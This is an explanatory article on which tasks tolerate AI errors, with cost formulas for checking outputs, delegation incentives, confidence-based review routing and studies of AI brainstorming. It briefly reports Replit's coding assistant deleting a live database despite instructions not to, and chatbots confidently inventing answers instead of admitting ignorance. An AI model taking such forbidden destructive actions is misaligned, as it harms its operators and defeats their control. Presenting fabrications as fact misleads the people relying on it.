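# Which Tasks Can Be Given to AI That Makes Mistakes

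## What makes a task tolerant of errors

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out jobs in several steps, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. All of them still make mistakes, but people use them for work ranging from party invitations to hospital notes. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the output is wrong, how much harm a wrong output does, and whether a person or a program catches it in time. A task is tolerant of errors when mistakes do little harm, or when an easy and dependable check stops them.

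### Why wrong answers look right

The most distinctive mistake of language models is the *hallucination*, content that a model makes up and presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

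Hallucinations come partly from the first stage of training, when developers fit a model to an enormous body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the text only once or not at all. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that the hallucination rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. It will state the wrong birthdays as fluently as the correct ones.

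In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (July 2025), the consultant John D. Cook calls AI hallucinations "plausible by construction". A model asked for the capital of Illinois might answer Chicago instead of Springfield, but it would not answer Seattle.

Readers can therefore no longer tell from style whether a writer was careful. The programmers' forum Stack Overflow faced this problem within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Users posted thousands of wrong AI answers that read like good ones, experts had to check them one by one, and the company banned AI answers within a week, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recounted that December in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

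Experiments suggest that people without training catch some errors in AI answers, but not dependably. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated even inaccurate AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people graded several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed errors. A more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), was more encouraging. In it, 115 people rated fifteen chatbot replies to medical questions, five of them wrong, and trusted the wrong replies about two points less on a seven-point scale. Still, 11% rated the wrong advice on heartburn as accurate, and 36% did so for the wrong advice on a headache with disturbed vision. The researchers judged which replies were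 wrong without a clinician.

### Why an accuracy score does not settle the matter

Choosing a model by how often it is right ignores how serious its mistakes are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that a benchmark score gives the same weight to a formatting slip and a deleted file. One of its examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

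An average also doesn't show whether the failures are predictable. If an agent always botches refunds in foreign currencies, its owner can keep those refunds away from it, but if it botches the same share of refunds at random, nobody knows which ones to check. Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research errands and simulated airline customer service, running each model five times on every task. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Accuracy had climbed over those two years, but overall reliability had improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The assistant's user reviews the output before it takes effect, while an autonomous system acts without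 that review.

A worse model can even score higher on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, which earned no credit under the accuracy score.

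Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and no answer earns nothing. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect to score c − (1 − c)L by answering, which is positive only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing improves the expected score only above 50% confidence. If it loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. Choosing the threshold requires knowing how the answer will be used. In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the load limit of an elevator.

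### The terms

An office might use an AI to read invoices and fill in the payments. The *error rate*, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong. If 3 in every 100 payments show the wrong amount, p is 3%. The *error cost*, L, is the loss when someone acts on a wrong output. If the office overpays a supplier by $400, L is $400.

A *check* is any step in which a person or a program tests outputs, either all of them or a sample, before anyone relies on them. The *checking cost*, v, is the time or money needed to check one output, such as the thirty seconds a clerk spends comparing the payment with the invoice. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the check finds. If the clerk notices two of the three bad payments, d is two-thirds. One payment in 100 still goes out wrong and costs the office money. This share is the *remaining error rate*, p(1 − d).

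*Verifiability* means how easily and reliably someone can check an output. An amount copied from an invoice is much more verifiable than a forecast of next year's sales. *Reversibility* means whether someone can undo the effects of an error, and how difficult that is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending it. The writer can delete a bad draft but cannot take back a message that a customer has read.

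*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. For example, a clerk might approve a payment of $4,000 even though the paper invoice on the desk is for $400.

### From three kinds of task to two axes

Narayanan and Kapoor's December 2022 essay for AI as Normal Technology was an early attempt to sort tasks by these properties. They argued that a chatbot trained to be plausible rather than truthful was a bad source of health advice, and named three kinds of task for which it could still be extremely useful:

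- tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program, since a programmer can usually confirm a bug once someone has pointed it out;
- tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction;
- tasks for which part of the training data acts as a source of truth, such as translation, since the web holds many pages in more than one language.

Debugging is on the list because its results are easy to check, fiction because errors do almost no harm, and translation because the error rate is low. Most later schemes kept ease of checking or harm from errors as a criterion. The error rate was a poor basis for a lasting scheme because it changes with every new model.

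A month later, the lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov drew a flowchart for ChatGPT users. It spread through university guides, and Royal Roads University credits a UNESCO guide as the source of the flowchart. In the version in ACU's student guide *AI basics*, the user first asks whether it matters that the output is true. If it doesn't, the tool is safe to use. If it does, the user needs the expertise to verify the output and must be able and willing to take full responsibility for any inaccuracies they miss.

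On the blog Pluralistic, the novelist and critic Cory Doctorow illustrates the importance of stakes with an app that describes the world aloud to visually impaired users. If it calls a green shirt blue, little happens, but if it wrongly calls a street safe to cross, someone may die. The same tool, with the same error rate, can therefore be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) argues that uses that tolerate faults bring in little money, while high-stakes uses need a human to review everything. For example, a radiologist who reviews properly spends as long on each X-ray as before, so the AI adds to the cost.

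That argument holds wherever checking work takes as long as doing it, but checking is often much faster. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Other work can take longer to check than to do. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second to propose but would take years to test. Software is the big exception to Doctorow's pessimism. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

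Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, because training needs a quick and trustworthy signal of success. If that is right, error rates will fall fastest on tasks where errors are already easiest to catch.

Cook put the two considerations on a graph in July 2025, with how serious an error would be along the bottom and how hard the output is to check up the side. Image generation sits in the bottom left corner, since a picture only has to look right. Tasks in the top right, where errors are serious and hard to find, are the ones to avoid. A task's position can also depend on who asks for it and for what. Code, in Cook's account, could sit anywhere, because an experienced programmer can find the faults in code they could have written themselves, while a novice generating code for a safety-critical system cannot.

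Other grids use different axes. *The Gen AI Playbook for Organizations* (Anand and Wu, 2025) also considers how serious errors would be, but pairs this with whether a task needs explicit data or human judgment. That second axis is closer to a predictor of how often AI will make mistakes than to a measure of how hard its work is to check. *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool*, published in March 2026 by the civic technology group mySociety, compares the effort of producing a solution without AI with the effort of verifying one. According to mySociety, AI is best suited to work that is hard to produce and easy to verify, while a human should do work that is easy to produce and hard to verify.

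Cook's graph has no place for what the work costs by hand, and mySociety's matrix has no axis for what an error costs. A full calculation needs both figures as well as the checking cost. For a first sorting, though, Cook's pair does most of the work:

| | Errors are cheap | Errors are costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks are easy** | A picture for a party invitation. One glance is enough, and a bad picture costs a second try. | Bank details copied from an invoice. A wrong account number can lose the money, but a look at the invoice exposes it. |
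| **Checks are hard** | A summary of 300 course evaluations. Only reading all 300 would test it, but a missed nuance does little harm. | Advice on whether a headache with disturbed vision can wait. A mistake can do lasting harm, and few patients can judge the answer. |

Tasks can move between corners. Letting an AI draft emails but not send them makes its errors less harmful. Preparing a check in advance can also help. Wei notes that reading code for mistakes is tedious, but that a good set of test cases makes any solution quick to check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a job until every piece is small enough to verify. mySociety did something similar when it wanted to extract the membership lists of parliamentary groups from dozens of websites. It feared that a language model would invent members, so it added a step in which ordinary code confirms that each extracted name appears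 on the site. This step catches invented names but not members the model overlooked.

### Whether anyone checks, and who pays

The table sorts tasks by how much work a check would take, but even an easy check may not get done. Cook mentions listening to an AI-narrated book full of mispronunciations and wondering why the producer had not fixed them. Someone could have found them just by listening, but either nobody did or nobody acted on them, and the listener was left annoyed.

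The two-axis grids also leave out the question of responsibility that was in Tiulkanov's flowchart. As the audiobook shows, the person who skips the check may not be the person who bears the loss. This omission matters most when a task is judged tolerant of errors because they do little harm to the user of the AI. Anand and Wu class résumé screening among the tasks where errors do little harm, because overlooking a marginal candidate creates only limited risk. The risk is limited for the employer, but the candidate loses a chance at a job.

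Inside an organisation, the same split can make it rational for a worker to skip a check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, while the employer bears a different loss from failure. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6; for the employer the figures are 14 and 12. The worker's effort also reduces the employer's payoff, but by only 30% as much as it reduces the worker's. If the effort of doing the task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 2.5, and delegating takes no effort, then delegating without checking raises the worker's payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 and lowers the employer's from 6.75 to 4.9.

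A worker who is good at spotting errors would still gain by checking, but one who is bad at it would find too few to be worth the effort. The model has a sharp threshold between the two, so a small difference in skill can separate someone who checks from someone who never does. This result does not depend on laziness or automation bias. A better AI does not necessarily help, because in the model, improving the AI can lead some workers to delegate more than is good for the employer.

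## Calculating whether an AI output is worth using

A person can use the AI's output unchecked, check it first, or do the task without AI. A sensible way to choose is to compare the average cost of each option, including the cost of mistakes. The comparison uses the error rate p, the error cost L, the checking cost v and the catch rate d, along with three more figures. The *cost by hand*, m, is what the task costs when a person does it without AI. The *human error rate*, q, is how often that person gets it wrong. The *repair cost*, r, is the cost of redoing the work after a check catches an error.

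### The three options

Using outputs without checking them requires nothing up front, but a share p of them is wrong and each wrong one causes a loss of L. The average loss per task is therefore pL.

Checking costs v on every task, whether or not the output is wrong. If a share p of outputs are wrong and the check catches a share d of those, someone redoes a share pd of all outputs, at a cost of r each. The errors that the check misses, a share p(1 − d) of all outputs, cost L each. The average cost per task is v + pdr + p(1 − d)L.

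Work by hand costs m every time, plus L whenever the person gets it wrong, so its average cost is m + qL.

Suppose a firm has an AI draft price quotes for its customers. One draft in ten is wrong, and a wrong quote costs the firm $1,000. Checking a draft takes $15 of an employee's time, while writing a quote from scratch or redoing a bad draft takes $60. Employees get 2% of their own quotes wrong. The table shows the average cost per quote when an error costs $1,000, much less, and much more.

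| | L = $1,000 | L = $10 | L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use unchecked** | $100.00 | $1.00 | $10,000.00 |
| **Check, catching 80% of errors** | $39.80 | $20.00 | $2,019.80 |
| **Check, catching 20% of errors** | $96.20 | $17.00 | $8,016.20 |
| **Do by hand** | $80.00 | $60.20 | $2,060.00 |

When an error costs $1,000, whether AI is worth using depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, using AI costs half as much as writing the quotes by hand. Below a catch rate of about 37%, writing them by hand is cheaper. Below about 16%, the review costs more than it saves.

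When an error costs $10, using the output unchecked is by far the cheapest option. The better reviewer is now the more expensive one, because the firm spends $60 redoing each quote whose mistake would have cost it $10. In general, a check saves money only if v is less than pd(L − r), which is the share of outputs in which it catches an error multiplied by the saving on each. No check can save money if repairing an error costs more than leaving it alone.

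When an error costs $100,000, labour costs hardly matter. The choice between checked AI and work by hand then depends on whether the remaining error rate, p(1 − d), is below the human error rate, q. With a catch rate of 80%, both rates are 2%, so checked AI keeps its small advantage in labour costs however much an error costs. With a catch rate of 75%, the remaining error rate is 2.5%, and work by hand is cheaper once an error costs more than $8,100.

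By the same arithmetic, unchecked use in the example beats work by hand only if an error costs less than m/(p − q), or $750. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this kind of break-even calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate and finds that the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. A client who had acted on a wrong answer would probably lose more than that.

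### What the formula leaves out

The formula for checked use assumes, not quite accurately, that the reviewer never rejects a good draft and that redone work is always correct. Suppose the reviewer who catches 80% of the bad quotes also rejects 10% of the good ones, and that employees redoing a quote make their usual 2% of mistakes. The average cost rises from $39.80 to $48.60, still well below $80. But 2.34% of quotes now go out wrong, counting the mistakes in redone quotes, so work by hand is now cheaper if an error costs more than about $10,200.

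The formula also treats the AI as free to run, which is usually accurate enough. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put dollar prices on mistakes, delays and refusals to answer. On difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering were worth their higher running cost once a mistake cost more than one cent. The cost of automated checks can be too large to ignore, because they can run many times within one task. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work made the job 2.1 to 3.9 times as expensive as running the agent without a checker.

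Telling the AI what to do also takes time, which should be added to both AI options if it is substantial. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that unfamiliar work still requires this time even when checking is perfect, because a person can know that an output is wrong without knowing what the right one would be.

The largest omission from claims about how much time AI saves is often the time spent checking its output. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it claimed that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure covers only the model's own working time. On the tasks that Lijo re-examines, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced drafts in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred them to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert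 reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times. Experts would have to redo fewer drafts from newer models. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft, even an instant and flawless model could not make the work more than 3.7 times faster.

A reviewer can also choose how long to check. Lijo assumes that each minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. The best plan is to check for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of the outputs still go out wrong, because beyond that point another minute of checking would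 save less than a minute on average.

On this model, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is so good that users stop checking its outputs. Making outputs easier to check reduces the errors that get through. The exact result depends on how quickly the returns to checking diminish. When Lijo tried other patterns of diminishing returns, the remaining error rate was no longer constant.

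### Why a worker may stop checking

So far, the person making the choice has also borne any loss from it. When the employer bears most of the loss instead, an employee who makes the choice can benefit from skipping a check, as in the earlier example from Huang and colleagues. In their model, the choice also depends on the worker's skills.

Workers can delegate any share of their tasks. They differ in how efficiently they do the task by hand and how well they find the AI's errors. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand, with the usual chance of getting it right.

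The worker's best choice falls into one of three regions:

- Workers who are quick by hand but poor at checking do the task themselves.
- Workers who are slow by hand and poor at checking delegate it and do not check.
- Workers who are good enough at checking delegate it and check.

A worker does best by delegating either all of the work or none of it, because the payoff changes in a straight line with the share delegated. If delegating one task in ten is better than doing them all by hand, delegating all ten is better still. A slight change in the worker's skill or in the AI can therefore move the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster and faster as the worker relies more on AI, the payoff no longer follows a straight line, and some workers delegate only part of their work.

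A better AI can move a worker across one of these boundaries and leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker is fairly efficient, succeeds 75% of the time by hand and has almost no ability to spot AI errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker's payoff is 3.25 by hand and 3.1 from unchecked delegation, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the payoff from delegation rises to 3.8 and the worker switches. The employer's payoff then falls from 7.125 to 6.2, below the example's minimum of 6.4 for a qualified worker.

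The AI has improved, but it is still worse than the person it replaced. On these figures, the worker gains by switching to the AI once it succeeds about 66% of the time, but the employer gains only once it succeeds about 74% of the time. Between those rates, switching makes sense for the worker but costs the employer money. Workers who do check the AI's output also have less reason to as it improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

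Huang and colleagues consider how an employer could reduce the losses from careless delegation. If the employer can observe checking, paying workers for it leads more of them to check and reduces these losses. Paying more for success has mixed effects, since the employer gives up part of its own gain and may see little change in behaviour. These results come from a model with chosen numbers, so they do not show how common harmful delegation is.

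### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

If the firm can tell which quotes are likely to be wrong, it doesn't need to check them all. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, checking a quote is worth the cost only if the quote has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. Suppose the firm uses the AI's confidence to split the quotes into two halves, one with a 1% error rate and the other with 19%. Checking only the second half lowers the average cost from $39.80 to about $36.

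The harm an error does can also vary from case to case. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 15,000 questions and gives each its own penalty for a wrong answer. The penalties are based on the judgments of language models, which looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. The paper also extends Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule by deducting C points when the model needlessly declines to answer, to account for the work of whoever has to handle the question instead. If a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). When a wrong answer loses 9 points and declining loses none, the threshold is 90%. If declining loses 2 points, it drops to 70%.

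A more capable model does not necessarily make this decision better. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But half of the test questions were ones a model should decline, for example because they lacked necessary information. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62% of these and GPT-5 declined 80%, so the newer model's overall score was slightly lower.

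In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI turn this kind of sorting into a procedure for deciding whether an organisation can put an AI agent to work. The procedure is called READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The organisation first sets a reliability target, the share of cases that the agent and its human reviewers together must get right. It then runs the agent on past cases with known answers and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets the target. Finally, it tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it. The policy passes only if the organisation can be 95% confident that the policy's reliability meets the target.

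Chatrath and colleagues tried this on audits of hospital records. The agent answered questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. The policy accepted answers above a chosen confidence level and sent the rest to a person. Sixteen AI systems each worked through 750 cases, half used to choose the policy and half to test it.

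GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But meeting a 76% accuracy target required sending 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to a person, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its verdicts were wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong verdict, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

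Such a policy worked poorly for two other systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and no cut-off between them was good enough, so it met the target only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed to send only 10.9% of its cases to a person and scored 76.2% on the test half. It still failed because the policy accepted so many of the agent's own verdicts that the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

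The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less precise than it looks. Each system gives only certain confidence levels, so its review rate can change only in steps, and a policy can overshoot the target. Sonnet 5's policy reached an estimated 85.6%, nearly ten points above the 76% target. At that target, Qwen 3.7 Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax M3, even though it had the same accuracy and a more informative confidence signal.

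The study also assumed, rather than measured, that human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. If they got only 80% right, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's would have to go to a person. At 90%, reviewers handling every case would be more accurate than either mixed policy, so the saving in labour comes with more errors. That may be acceptable when errors are minor, but when they are very serious, the earlier rule applies and people should look at every case.

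Combining AI with people can still cut costs substantially when people are expensive and accurate. In tests in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a policy that used AI scores and consulted people selectively cost 35% to 39% less than using people alone for the same error targets. The saving was greatest when the targets were strictest.

### A decision matrix instead of a formula

Many teams have no figures to put into any of these calculations. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers them a decision matrix, part of a set of working rules called the Human–AI Integration Framework. The team rates each kind of task on four things: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that kind of task before. The matrix converts the ratings into one of five levels of freedom for the AI:

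- **AI-restricted:** the team does the task without AI.
- **Tier 1:** a person does the work with some help from AI.
- **Tier 2:** the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it.
- **Tier 3:** a person reviews only a sample, starting at 20% if the team has no record of past errors.
- **Tier 4:** the AI works alone within set limits, and the team audits it from time to time.

If a task is well defined and easy to verify, and the AI has an established record on it, it goes to Tier 3 when errors are minor and Tier 2 when they are moderate or serious. A task that is hard to verify goes to Tier 1, or is off limits to AI if errors are serious. A task moves up a tier after a run of working cycles without a critical error, from three cycles for the first step to eight for the last. It moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger the move. Bara makes promotion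 slower than demotion because teams under pressure tend to hand over too much too soon.

The ratings correspond roughly to parts of the formula. The AI's record stands in for p, ease of verification for v and d, and seriousness for L. The matrix has no rating for the cost of doing the task by hand or for the human error rate, so it cannot show whether doing the task by hand would be better. If people get a task wrong 30% of the time and an AI gets it wrong 5% of the time, the formula favours the AI even when nobody can check its output. The matrix would still rule out AI for that task if errors were serious.

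No one has tested the matrix in practice either. Bara illustrates it with an invented software team and describes the thresholds as estimates that need calibration. Counting cycles is also a weak test of reliability, because eight cycles might contain thousands of outputs or a few dozen. The matrix is most useful for making a team state which tasks it has handed over and who reviews them. The team can then collect the figures for a proper calculation where the stakes justify the effort.

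### Where the calculation fails

Often nobody knows the error rate. The usual way to find it is to check a sample thoroughly, but showing that the rate is low takes a large sample. As Lijo explains, k correct outputs in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. In Lijo's example, checking was no longer worthwhile once the error rate fell below 0.85%, and showing that an AI is below that rate would take 352 audited outputs with no errors. The result would also apply only to that model and that kind of task.

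Reviewers who misjudge an AI's error rate check its work too much or too little. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes that an error-prone AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The test used one model and a small number of briefs, and human reviewers may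 behave differently.

The catch rate is even harder to measure, because the errors reviewers miss go unrecorded. Bara suggests planting known errors and counting how many reviewers find, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Another method is to compare results with and without AI. Huang and colleagues did this for one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The AI alone was fully correct on 36.8% of them, the clinician alone on 44.7%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%, which implies a catch rate of about 9%. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is only one X-ray, so the estimate is mainly an illustration. A rough figure is sometimes enough, though, as for the firm in the quotes example, which needs to know only whether its reviewers catch more than 37% of the errors.

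Errors that occur together cause a different problem. If the AI makes unrelated mistakes in 10% of quotes, a firm that sends out 1,000 can expect about 100 bad ones, spread over many days. If the AI uses an outdated price list on one day in ten, every quote on that day is wrong. If each bad quote costs $1,000, the average cost is the same in both cases, but a firm that can survive a few bad quotes a day may not survive a hundred at once. Checking a large sample of quotes from a good day would also miss the errors made on a bad day. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend treating related cases, such as several from the same patient, as a group and not as separate pieces of evidence.

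Reviewers can also miss the same errors. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of the errors would together let through only 0.4% of the quotes if they missed errors independently, but 2% if they missed the same ones. The assumption that people would get 90% of the hospital cases right may be wrong for a similar reason. The cases sent to them are the ones on which the AI was least confident, and those may be hard for people as well.

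Rare catastrophes are easy to leave out of L. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 wrong quotes cost $1,000 each and the other costs $5 million. The average error then costs about $6,000, but a firm that reviewed 200 past errors would probably find no catastrophe and would estimate L at $1,000. With a catch rate of 50%, the firm would calculate that a checked quote costs $68 and a handwritten one $80. The true averages are about $318 and $180, so the firm would wrongly choose checked quotes over handwritten ones.

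Even the correct average may not be enough to decide whether to use the output if one such loss would ruin the firm. READY lets an organisation also limit the average loss in the worst cases, say the worst 1%. That average is hard to estimate from a small test. The hospital study tested each policy on 375 cases, so the worst 1% is about four cases. The study did not apply such a limit, and it counted every wrong verdict as equally bad.

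The calculation also depends on whose losses go into L. If a wrong quote costs $1,000 but customers bear $900 of it, the firm's own L is $100. Unchecked use then costs the firm $10 per quote, compared with $21.80 with a good check, so the firm skips the check. If the customers' losses are included, unchecked use costs $100 per quote and checked use costs $39.80. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that liability and insurance rules change how much an organisation can afford to spend on verification. If the firm had to compensate its customers in full, its L would be $1,000 and the check would be worth paying for.

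## Picking from many ideas in brainstorming

Brainstorming is the usual example of an error-tolerant task because people choose among the ideas before they act on any of them. A firm can ignore a bad suggestion for a product name, but it may lose money if it sends a customer a wrong price quote. In the cost formula, p can be very high as long as L is close to zero for every idea that nobody picks. An AI that suggests 95 useless names and five good ones is still useful, provided that someone recognises one of the five.

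The best idea therefore matters far more than the average one. As Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, "variance is your friend". Generating more ideas or raising their average quality improves the best idea, and so does a wider spread of quality, which would be a defect in almost any other kind of work.

### How good the best of many ideas is

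If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 ideas is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 99.4% of all ideas. This figure assumes that the ideas are independent and that the person choosing can tell which is best.

Ideas from one source may share strengths and weaknesses. If the quality of any two ideas correlates at 0.5, half of the variance is shared by the whole batch, and choosing among its ideas can't improve that half. The remaining spread is √0.5, or about 0.71, times the original. The expected quality of the best of 100 ideas therefore falls to 1.77 standard deviations above average, about the same as for the best of 16 independent ideas.

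A poor judge reduces the gain from choosing even more. If the picker's judgement correlates only 0.3 with true quality, the gain is 0.3 times what a perfect judge would get, and the idea picked from 100 independent ones averages 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. That is better than about 77% of ideas, but a perfect judge would do better on average with only three to choose from.

The table shows how far above the mean the picked idea lies, in standard deviations.

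| Ideas to choose from | Perfect judge | Judgement correlates 0.3 with quality |
|---|---|---|
| **10 independent** | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| **100 independent** | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| **1,000 independent** | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| **100 correlated at 0.5** | 1.77 | 0.38 |

The last figure is so low because ideas of similar quality are also harder to tell apart. When the judge is poor, the average quality of the ideas matters more. If an AI's average idea is half a standard deviation better, the picked idea improves by that much no matter who picks it, while going from 100 ideas to 1,000 with a poor judge adds only 0.22 standard deviations.

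### Early results with products and stories

*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, July 2023) compared GPT-4 with students at an elite university who had taken a product design course before chatbots were widely available. The task was to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. Terwiesch and colleagues, largely the same group, later published the full results.

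Researchers drew 200 student ideas at random and had GPT-4 write another 200. GPT-4 wrote half of its ideas from the same instructions the students received, and half from a prompt that also included six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3% for its ideas with examples. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

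In *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, GPT-4 dominated the top 40 ideas because its ideas were better on average than the students'. The paper attributed GPT-4's success partly to the "high variance" of its ideas, which would make its unreliability an advantage, but the full results don't support that explanation because the spread of quality was about the same for both groups. Raters also found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel. Among ideas that scored above the median on both novelty and purchase intent, GPT-4 and the students contributed equal numbers.

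In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran a similar test with fiction, asking 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some writers worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9.0%, compared with working alone.

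The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a test of creativity. Access to the AI made little difference for the most creative writers. The stories written with AI were also more alike. On average, similarity rose by about a tenth of the whole range found among stories written without AI.

### Whether the ideas are varied enough

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) examined this loss of variety in data from earlier experiments by Lee and Chung, in which people completed small creative tasks with or without ChatGPT and each submitted one idea. The ChatGPT-assisted ideas were more creative when judged one at a time. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the original analysis and got the same results, with gains of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

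The same ideas looked worse when judged as a set. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people working without ChatGPT did not overlap. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced variety in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

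Terwiesch and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4's product ideas. They used a program that converts each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pairs of student ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, where 1 means identical, and pairs of GPT-4 ideas averaged 0.41 or more. Most of the gap remained after an AI rewrote every idea, so differences in writing style can't explain all of it.

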